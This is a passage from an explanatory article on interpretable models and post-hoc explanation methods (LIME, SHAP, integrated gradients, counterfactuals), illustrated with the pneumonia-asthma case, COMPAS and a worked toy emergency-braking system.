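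Koike also doubts that such models are as readable as people claim. The fitted curves are often too jagged for an expert to check against what is known about the subject. There can also be too many graphs for anyone to study before trusting an alert. By default, EBM allows five times as many pairs as inputs, so a health dataset with 21 inputs could produce 21 curves and 105 contour maps.

Koike's alternative restricts every term to a single smooth hill or dip over two inputs. One such model predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic from just three terms. For one passenger, the sum is

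−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 ≈ −1.92

This gives a 13% chance of survival, and the passenger did die. Nearly all of the total comes from the second term, which lowers the score of older passengers in the cheaper classes. With 15 such terms, these models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs, but generally slightly less accurate than EBM with pairs. So even among interpretable models, the ones that are easier to read can be less accurate.

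### Asthma and pneumonia

Reading a model can reveal a dangerous mistake that accuracy tests miss. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned rules from the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

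Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the data, asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients. This was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that followed the rule would have treated asthmatics as low-risk and sent them home, withdrawing the care that had kept them alive. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they had no way of finding out what else it had learned.

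Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, with an additive model that included pairs of inputs. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) reports that the pneumonia dataset had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and that 10.86% of the patients died. The additive model was about as accurate as the black boxes, and it had learned the asthma pattern too. This time the doctors could see the pattern on a graph and remove it, because setting one term of a sum to zero leaves all the other curves unchanged. A neural network has no single part that an engineer could delete in this way. Dropping the asthma column before training is not enough either, since another column, such as wheezing, may carry much of the same information.

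An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Asthmatics also died less often in the records held back for testing, which came from the same hospitals, so a model with the asthma rule would have scored slightly better than one without it. The test measures how well a model predicts deaths among patients who got the usual care, but the hospital needed to know which patients would die without that care.

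However, the study doesn't show that readable models are safe. The doctors spotted this pattern because they already knew that asthma was dangerous, and they might have accepted an equally false pattern involving an obscure blood test. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* found that different methods of fitting additive models can find different patterns in the same data. The Rashomon effect also applies to readable models, so a clear graph may show only one of several explanations that fit the data.

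### COMPAS and the case against explaining black boxes

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that judges may consider the score as long as it does not determine the sentence. The court also required reports containing the score to include written warnings about its limitations. These warnings might make a judge more careful, but they don't help her tell whether a particular score is wrong.

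Rudin compares COMPAS with the four-line list above, using the Florida data:

| | COMPAS | CORELS rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More than 130 factors | Age, prior offences and, optionally, sex |
| Open to inspection | No | Yes |
| Cost | Licence fee | Free |
| Rates of correct and false predictions | Similar | Similar |

The number of inputs matters because clerks make typing errors. If they enter 1% of answers incorrectly, the chance of at least one mistake is 73% with 130 answers (1 − 0.99^130) and 3% with three.

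Similar error rates don't mean either tool predicts well. The first rule also predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, even if he has never been in trouble. Publishing the list lets his lawyer object to that prediction but doesn't make it fair. Experts designed COMPAS; it isn't a complex machine-learning model, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence against secrecy, but we can't learn much from it about whether a rule list can replace a neural network.

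Rudin argues more broadly that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. One reason is that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes misdescribe it, which Rao later proved.

An explanation may also predict a model's output correctly from inputs the model doesn't use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in these data, so a model that includes race can approximate scores calculated without it. Her argument doesn't settle whether COMPAS's results are fair to black defendants.

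Another problem is that users often have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. A judge who doesn't know what a score includes can't sensibly adjust it. With a points score, she could see that the seriousness of the crime isn't one of the listed factors.

Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to also report how accurate interpretable methods are. Either law would force companies to at least try an interpretable model. They have little reason to do so now, because it is hard to charge for a model that is just a four-line list.

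Some parts of Rudin's argument are weaker than others. An explanation that is right nine times out of ten could still help a developer find faults, even if nobody should rely on it in court. Building a good interpretable model also takes expertise and computing time. Rudin admits this but argues that, for high-stakes decisions, using a flawed model is worse. Her case depends mostly on how often a readable model performs as well as a complex one.

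### Testing the trade-off

The idea that more readable models are less accurate owes much to a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency. A version in *XAI* (Gunning, Stefik and colleagues, 2019) shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, decision trees as the most explainable and least accurate, and other methods in between. Gunning and colleagues call the graph "notional". Rudin points out that it is not based on data and has no units on its axes, and asks whether it would be fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018.

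The Royal Society's briefing takes a middle position. It accepts a trade-off in some settings, because simple models can't learn as much from vast amounts of data as deep learning can. But it denies that the trade-off is linear, with each gain in explainability reducing accuracy, and notes that simple and complex models differ little in accuracy on some structured problems.

Readability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using messy records dating back to the 1890s. When the data were held fixed, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from reading the results, noticing errors in the data and starting again. The best predictors were small models with meaningful inputs. Benchmarks can't measure this advantage because everyone has to use the same fixed data.

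Recent benchmarks provide a better test than the chart. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. This means that the more readable model is not always less accurate, though it may still be less accurate on average.

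Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard that can show the accuracy gap between simple and complex models. They went through 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. Each method gets an Elo rating, as chess players do, and an untuned random forest (a large collection of decision trees) is fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means the higher-rated method should win 91% of the time.

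*TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a new model, reproduces the full leaderboard as of October 2026. The table below lists five of the leaderboard's 99 entries and shows how often EBM should beat each of the others, based on their ratings. The last column gives the average gap in error between each method and the best one on each dataset.

| Method | Rating | EBM should win | Gap to the best |
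|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pre-trained network) | 1,957 | 1% | 4% |
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 1,336 | 34% | 18% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,220 | – | 21% |
| Random forest, untuned | 1,000 | 78% | 28% |
| Linear model | 949 | 83% | 35% |

EBM does better than a linear model and isn't far behind XGBoost, for years the leading black box on tabular data. That fits what Kruschel and colleagues found. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, often artificial ones, excelled on small datasets. These networks now lead overall by a wide margin. So the claim that black boxes gain nothing on tabular data has become weaker since Rudin made it.

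By the same calculation, EBM should beat XGBoost 40% of the time when the output is a category, such as stroke or no stroke, but only 14% of the time when it is a number. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose the most accuracy where many inputs interact at once. In lending, *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) still describes a choice between logistic regression, which is easy to interpret, and more accurate collections of decision trees.

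A 21% gap means, very roughly, that the best method would make 79 errors where EBM makes 100. The citizens' juries considered a far larger gap, in which the explainable system made five times as many errors as the unexplained one. Still, 21 avoidable errors out of every 100 that EBM makes would be hard to defend in a hospital. But the pneumonia study shows that some of a model's measured accuracy can come from patterns that would kill people if a hospital acted on them. TabArena leaves out tasks where conditions change between training and use, so it can't show how much of the best method's lead would remain after such a change.

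Given these results, the ban in Rudin's stronger proposal would rarely apply if "equally well" means exactly as accurate, because some black box will nearly always be slightly more accurate. The ban would need to allow readable models a margin of extra errors, and someone would have to decide how large. For noisy problems such as predicting reoffending, where a few rules did as well as 130 factors, even a narrow margin might be enough.

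### A map between two networks

Readable models suit tables because each column has a fixed meaning. Pixels in a scan don't, since the same spot could be bone in one patient and brain in the next if their heads are tilted differently. For a scan with a million pixels, an additive model would need a million curves, plus up to 500 billion more terms if it included pairs of pixels. It still couldn't capture the shape of a blood vessel, which depends on many pixels together. Words also depend on context, so "haemorrhage" in a doctor's note means the opposite after "no evidence of". On both scans and text, no rule list or points score comes close to the accuracy of a large neural network.

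Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can build some interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. A network can, for example, compare parts of a new image with parts of examples it has already seen, and let the user look at the matches. Medical images need this kind of check. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

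The retinal system from DeepMind and Moorfields splits the task between two networks. The first turns a scan into a readable map of the eye, and the second uses that map to make the diagnosis. The Royal Society calls such a system decomposable.

The map differs from a post-hoc explanation because it is part of the calculation. The second network receives only the map, not the scan, so its diagnosis can depend only on what the map contains. By comparing the map with the scan, a doctor can spot that the first network has labelled a shadow as a haemorrhage, and discount the diagnosis. If the map is right but the diagnosis looks wrong, the fault is in the second network. The split also makes maintenance easier. When the developers adapted the system to a second type of scanner, they retrained only the first network, because a map of the eye means the same thing whichever machine took the scan.

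But the map leaves both steps unexplained. It doesn't show why the first network labelled a patch as a haemorrhage, although this matters less when a doctor can check the label by eye. The second step is harder to check, because a doctor can see the map and the diagnosis but not how the network weighed one region against another. If the map shows both a haemorrhage and a build-up of fluid, she can't tell from the map which one led to the diagnosis, or whether the diagnosis would have changed without the haemorrhage.

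The design also relies on people knowing in advance what the map should show. Specialists labelled example scans by hand, using categories that eye doctors already agreed on. If a disease has an early sign that nobody has named, a single network trained directly on the scans might learn to use it, but the two-step system could lose that sign before it reaches the second network. A self-driving car that passed a list of labelled objects from its cameras to its steering would have the same limitation. An engineer could check whether a cyclist was on the list, but the car could not respond properly to an object that its designers had given no label.

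## Explaining a black-box decision from its inputs and outputs

When a readable model would be too inaccurate, developers usually keep the black box and try to explain its decisions afterwards. Most post-hoc methods change the inputs, record what happens to the output, and use the results to briefly explain one decision.

An invented emergency-braking system makes these methods easy to compare, because it is small enough to check by hand. It has three signals, each either 1 or 0. R is 1 if the radar picks up an echo, C is 1 if the camera finds a match for an obstacle, and L is 1 if there is an object in the car's lane. The system computes

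s = 0.2 + 0.5 × R × C + 0.2 × L

and brakes if s is at least 0.6.

When the radar and the camera both respond, the score is at least 0.7 and the car brakes. Otherwise the score is at most 0.4 and the car doesn't brake. So L affects the score but never the decision. Suppose an investigator has a record of one moment when all three signals were on, the score was 0.9 and the car braked, and she wants to know why it braked. She can't see the formula, but she can run the system on any inputs she likes.

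### LIME and its neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on a local surrogate. A model may be far too complex to summarise as a whole, but for cases similar to the one in question it may behave almost like a simple points score. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the case as a set of parts that are either present or absent. For a document the parts can be words, and for an image they can be patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
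2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off (for an image, greyed out).
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a points score that uses at most K of the parts.

The fit minimises

sum over copies of weight × (model's output − surrogate's output)²

where weight = exp(−distance² / σ²). The method needs no access to the model's insides, only permission to run it many times. But the user has to choose the parts, the limit K, a measure of distance, and σ, which sets how wide the neighbourhood is.

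The braking system has only eight possible cases, so the investigator can try them all. If she weights them equally, the best surrogate is

0.075 + 0.25R + 0.25C + 0.2L

| Signals on | System's score | Brakes? | Surrogate's score | Surrogate brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | No | 0.075 | No |
| R | 0.2 | No | 0.325 | No |
| C | 0.2 | No | 0.325 | No |
| L | 0.4 | No | 0.275 | No |
| R, L | 0.4 | No | 0.525 | No |
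| C, L | 0.4 | No | 0.525 | No |
| R, C | 0.7 | Yes | 0.575 | No |
| R, C, L | 0.9 | Yes | 0.775 | Yes |

The surrogate agrees with the system in seven of the eight cases, but a rule of never braking would agree in six. The surrogate misses one of the two cases in which the car brakes. For the case it is supposed to explain, it gives a score of 0.775, while the true score is 0.9.

The result depends heavily on the settings. Suppose the investigator narrows the neighbourhood by dividing a copy's weight by four for each signal that differs from the recorded case. The best surrogate becomes −0.12 + 0.4R + 0.4C + 0.2L, which gets all eight decisions right. The lane signal now looks half as important as the radar, down from 80%, although the car hasn't changed. If she goes back to equal weights but sets K to 2, LIME drops the lane signal and again gets every decision right, even though the scores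 fit less well. An investigator who didn't already know the formula would have no obvious reason to prefer one of these settings.

LIME can still be useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one post gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion, so a developer could see the fault without knowing the exact weights. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

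The method also has limits that changing its settings can't fix. If a model labels an image "retro" because of its sepia tint, switching patches on and off can't reveal this, because the tint isn't in any one patch. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no points score will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the score fits the model's outputs on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

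### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a score among inputs that interact. They come from a 1953 method in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its players. In machine learning, the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known version, and showed that several existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same additive form.

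The share of input i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives an equivalent description that is easier to follow. If the inputs are added one at a time, the Shapley value of i is the change in the output when i is added, averaged over all possible orders.

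For the braking decision, the score is 0.2 when all three signals are at zero. The radar adds 0.5 if the camera is already on and nothing if it isn't. The camera comes on before the radar in three of the six possible orders, so the radar's average contribution is 0.25. The camera's is also 0.25, by the same reasoning, and the lane signal always adds 0.20. Together they add 0.70, which is the difference between 0.2 and the final score of 0.9.

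Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The shares and the starting value must add up to the model's output. An input that is absent from the case must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every situation, its share must not fall. LIME with its usual weights can break these conditions, as the surrogate did when it gave 0.775 instead of 0.9.

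The conditions are reasonable, but they don't determine which output to divide. The investigator asked why the car braked, and the lane signal has a share of 0.20 in the score even though it never affects braking. If she divides the decision instead, counting braking as 1 and not braking as 0, the lane signal's share is 0 and the other two signals get 0.5 each. The score's shares aren't wrong, though. Engineers could learn from the score, but not from the decision, that raising the threshold to 0.8 would make the lane signal matter, because the car would then brake only with all three signals on.

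Shapley values also don't show that the car needs both sensors. A system that simply added points, 0.2 + 0.25R + 0.25C + 0.2L, would have identical Shapley values for this case. But it would brake on a radar echo and an object in the lane with no camera match, since 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.65, while the real system would score 0.4 and not brake. The Shapley-Taylor index, an extension included in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), can assign credit to pairs of inputs. It would give 0.5 to the radar and camera together, nothing to either alone and 0.2 to the lane signal, which recovers the formula. With many inputs, though, the list of pairs would be too long to read.

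Most models can't run with an input missing, so the user has to decide what "absent" means. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline, such as all zeros. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show how arbitrary this can be with a model in which being male lowers the prediction by 10. For the same man and model, his sex gets a share of −10 if the data record men as 1, but zero if they record men as 0. In the braking example, the baseline could instead be a moment when the camera responded to a poster of a pedestrian, the radar did not respond and the lane was clear. Against that baseline, the radar's share is 0.5 and the camera's is zero.

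To avoid relying on one baseline, many users fill in the absent inputs with values from real records and average the results. There are two common ways to do this:

- *Marginal*: draw the missing values from the whole dataset, ignoring the inputs that are present. This can create impossible cases, such as a very heavy patient with a very low body mass index, and the model may behave oddly on them.
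- *Conditional*: draw only values that are plausible given the inputs that are present. This avoids impossible cases but can give credit to inputs the model never uses.

Chen and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. An engineer looking for a bug would find this misleading, but someone who suspects that a lender is using postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity might want this kind of result. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional values but suggested computing it with marginal ones, because conditional values are hard to estimate. So two people can truthfully say they used SHAP and still report different numbers for the same decision.

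### Gradients and integrated gradients

An image may have a million pixels, and testing them in combination is hopeless. Gradients are a shortcut. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to draw saliency maps, pictures in which the brightest spots mark the pixels with the most influence. For the pixel in row i and column j, the map shows

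M(i, j) = largest of |∂S/∂I(i, j, c)| over the colour channels c

where S is the network's score for a category, such as "pedestrian", and I is the image. The calculation uses back-propagation, the same backward pass through the network that training uses, and one pass covers every pixel. It requires access to the network itself, so an outsider who can only submit images and read the answers can't do it this way. It also requires inputs that can vary smoothly, which rules out the yes-or-no signals of the braking example.

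A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in an input, so it can make an important input look irrelevant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, a slight change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

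Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, adding up gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. As with Shapley values, the attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, and users can check whether they took enough by comparing the sum of the attributions with that difference.

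Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions concentrated on what looked like lesions. They were positive around the edges and negative in the middle, which suggested that the network was responding to the boundary of each lesion.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit for the same output differently. Suppose a car's confidence that there is an obstacle equals the weaker of two readings, 1 from the radar and 3 from the camera, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the radar, because its reading is always the weaker one on the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each sensor half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function, call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". An engineer deciding which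 sensor to upgrade would probably find the integrated gradients more helpful, since a stronger camera reading would not change the confidence. But only the Shapley values reflect that the confidence would also be zero without the camera.

The original argument for integrated gradients was that no other method of its type had certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that researchers have since found counterexamples to those claims, and they prove uniqueness again from different sets of conditions. Even a sound uniqueness proof doesn't determine which baseline to use. Users often choose a black image, but a black pixel then gets an attribution of zero, because its difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero. If a self-driving car detects a pedestrian in black clothes at night,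 the attribution map may leave out most of the pedestrian.

### The smallest change that alters the outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different to change a decision. In their standard example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan and would have got it with an income of £45,000. This explanation requires no understanding of the model. For ordinary people, they preferred it to local surrogates, partly because surrogates can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even when the model has only one variable. A European court ruling has since lent support to a similar approach.

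To find a counterfactual, a program holds the model fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, y′ is the output the user wants, and d measures how far the altered input is from the real one. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck on a change that isn't the smallest, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

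The distance is the most important choice. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = sum over inputs k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much input k usually varies. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the input varies a lot between people. Adding up plain differences, without squaring them, favours answers that alter only a few inputs.

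They tested this on a small neural network that predicted American law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, LSAT entrance exam score and race. For one white student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the network predicted slightly better results than average. With ordinary squared distance, the inputs that would have made the prediction exactly average were a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. With the recommended distance, they were an exam score of 34 and the same grade average. For another student, squared distance produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

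For both black students in the published examples, the recommended distance measure gave a counterfactual that raised the exam score and changed the student's race to white, so the network's predictions depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, although they came from the same network. A rejected applicant therefore can't conclude from a counterfactual about income that race played no part.

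For the braking decision, the natural distance is the number of signals that change. Switching off the lane signal leaves the score at 0.7, and the car still brakes. Switching off either the radar or the camera lowers the score to 0.4. This gives two equally small counterfactuals: the car would not have braked without the radar echo, and it would not have braked without the camera match. Together they show that the car needed both sensors to brake. Reporting only one counterfactual would make a single sensor look responsible, and a manufacturer in a dispute with its camera supplier could choose which one to report.

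The recommended distance can't break the tie here because its formula divides by each signal's median absolute deviation, which is zero for a yes-or-no signal that is off more than half the time. The user has to set a scale by hand, and the sensor whose change she gives the smaller distance becomes the explanation.

Counterfactuals show how changing the inputs would change a model's output, but not what those changes would do in the real world. Wachter and colleagues also built a network that scored diabetes risk, and told one woman that her score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. This doesn't mean that bringing her insulin to that level would reduce her chance of diabetes. The search treats the inputs as independent, but a real treatment might change several at once.

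### When the car does not brake

After an accident, people are more likely to ask why a car failed to brake. Suppose the radar echo and the lane signal were on but the camera did not respond. The two active signals add 0.2 each, so the score is 0.4 and the car does not brake.

The counterfactual, that the car would have braked if the camera had responded, is immediately useful. Shapley values with a baseline of zeros give 0.20 to the lane signal and nothing to the radar or the camera. The camera gets nothing because its value is the same as in the baseline, so the explanation omits the signal that mattered most. The investigator can fix this by using a moment when all three signals were on as the baseline. The accident's score is then 0.5 lower than the baseline's, and the camera accounts for the whole difference. LIME has a similar problem if it only switches off parts that are present,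 as in the procedure above, because it never turns the camera on.

None of these explanations shows why the camera did not respond. The investigator would have to separately analyze the camera's own network, whose inputs are pixels. A saliency map might then show that the network was most sensitive to a patch of wet road. The Royal Society says such maps can help an expert see which inputs are most relevant but give limited insight into how the model uses them. The map would not show whether the wet road raised or lowered the network's confidence that the image contained a person.

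Because explanations depend so much on the user's choices, some researchers want people to publish those choices with every explanation. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a card that states what an explanation guarantees, with worked examples for counterfactuals in lending and SHAP in medical diagnosis. According to the paper, both methods are sensitive to how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, and an adversary can manipulate SHAP. Disclosure would let another expert repeat the braking analysis with a different baseline, but it would help a driver less, because a driver is unlikely to know which baseline to ask for.

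### Computing cost, by type of data

The braking system has only eight possible cases, but an exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every subset of inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each added input. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) gives the number of new runs as 2ᵏ − 2 for k inputs when the first and last outputs are already known, which is six for the braking system. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 inputs. It takes about a million runs with 20 inputs and about a billion with 30, or about 12 days for the latter if each run takes a thousandth of a second.

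Sampling makes the calculation manageable. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), which presents a newer way to estimate the values, reports tests with a limit of 10,000 evaluations, each taking between 0.001 and 1 second. At that limit, one explanation takes from ten seconds to nearly three hours. If the user fills in absent inputs from 100 real records, each evaluation needs 100 runs of the model.

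The table below shows the estimated time to explain one camera frame, assuming the network takes 0.02 seconds per run and three times as long to compute a gradient, with runs done one at a time.

| Method | Work for one decision | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1 gradient | 0.06 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 gradients | 1.2 to 18 seconds |
| Counterfactual search | Varies, say 1,000 gradients | 1 minute |
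| LIME | 5,000 runs | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Sampled Shapley values | 10,000 runs | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 image patches | About 1 million runs | Nearly 6 hours |

Running many copies at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. Even so, a car at 100 km/h covers 33 metres in 1.2 seconds. Only the plain saliency map is nearly fast enough, and a driver about to hit a cyclist couldn't use it anyway. In a vehicle, these methods are realistic mainly for investigations afterwards, so the car has to record its inputs and the exact version of the software it was running.

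Decisions based on tables of data are the easiest to explain. The columns have meanings, there are often few of them, and a counterfactual such as a higher income makes sense to the person it concerns. For models built from decision trees, the program TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate Shapley values exactly, without running through every subset of inputs. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of trees, the number of end points per tree and the square of the depth, so 500 trees with 64 end points each and a depth of six need only about a million basic steps. LIME is also quick on such models. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Conditional Shapley values are still harder to calculate, because they require an estimate of which values are plausible together. *Computing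 Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to make this estimate with the pre-trained networks that now rank highest for accuracy on tables.

For images, gradients are the practical choice if the user has access to the network. Shapley values for single pixels take too long to compute. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels in one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Grouping the pixels into patches makes LIME and sampled Shapley values possible, but the patches limit what the explanation can show. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes per image to run LIME on a large network, and current hardware is much faster. According to *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025), companies that build driving systems often attach LIME, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM to a finished vision network. Grad-CAM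 uses gradients at a late layer of the network to produce a coarse map of regions in a single backward pass. Separate tests are needed to check whether the network relied on the highlighted regions.

Counterfactual search works badly on raw images. The smallest change that alters a network's output is often too faint to see, and attackers use almost the same search to fool image classifiers. A doctor would learn nothing from hearing that a stroke alert would not have appeared if 3,000 pixels had been slightly darker. Wachter and colleagues warned that the altered image must be realistic as well as close to the original, and that researchers needed better ways to describe what real images look like before anyone could rely on counterfactuals for them.

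Sensor streams, such as heart traces and radar signals, are hard to explain one reading at a time. Ten seconds at 100 readings a second gives 1,000 inputs, each almost a copy of its neighbours. Replacing one reading with zero creates a spike that no working sensor would produce, while replacing it with a typical value may change nothing. Treating whole segments as inputs, such as a single heartbeat, makes more sense. ShapeX, a method designed for such data, explains a classifier through short characteristic segments. *ShapeX* (2025) reports that the method scored 0.72 out of 1 for picking out the relevant parts of heart traces, compared with 0.49 for integrated gradients. Speed also matters more for sensor streams, because the readings keep coming. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers programs that learn to act by trial and error, cites researchers who found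 LIME too slow for use in real time.

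## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

The Royal Society warned that a post-hoc explanation can be plausible but inaccurate, and a reader can't tell whether it is accurate just by reading it. Researchers call how accurately an explanation describes what the model did its faithfulness. With the braking system, an investigator could check an explanation against the formula. A large neural network has no formula short enough to read, so she would have to test faithfulness indirectly.

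### Scrambling the network

An explanation that depends on what a network has learned should change when someone destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps in two ways. First, they replaced the learned weights of trained image-recognition networks with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and drew a new map at each stage. Second, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might carry the label "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ a lot from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

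Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation failed. This method computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. In the first test, its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without any model or training data. On a brain scan, such a map might outline a haemorrhage and persuade a doctor that the network had found it. But the method would draw much the same outline for a network that had learned nothing.

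In the integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. But the pattern of positive and negative attributions changed almost immediately, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero. The shape remained because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map keeps some of the photograph's structure. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps by eye can be misleading.

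Passing these tests doesn't make an explanation correct. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) argues that a method that mixed random noise into its maps would pass easily, because it would produce a different map every time. The paper also argues that scrambling the layers nearest the output changes some of the network's internal activity only mildly, so a good explanation should still resemble the original, but that resemblance lowers its score on the test.

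### Deleting the inputs that an explanation names

If an explanation names the inputs that mattered, deleting them should change the output a lot, and keeping only those inputs should change it very little. The two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = score with all inputs − score without the named inputs

sufficiency = score with all inputs − score with only the named inputs

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

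Suppose one explanation of the braking decision names the radar and the camera, and another names the radar and the lane signal. Only the first is correct, because the lane signal never affects the decision.

| Inputs named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Radar and lane signal | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

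The correct explanation scores better than the wrong one on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Deleting the radar alone removes the 0.5 points that the radar and the camera contribute together. Also deleting the camera makes no difference, while deleting the lane signal removes another 0.2 points.

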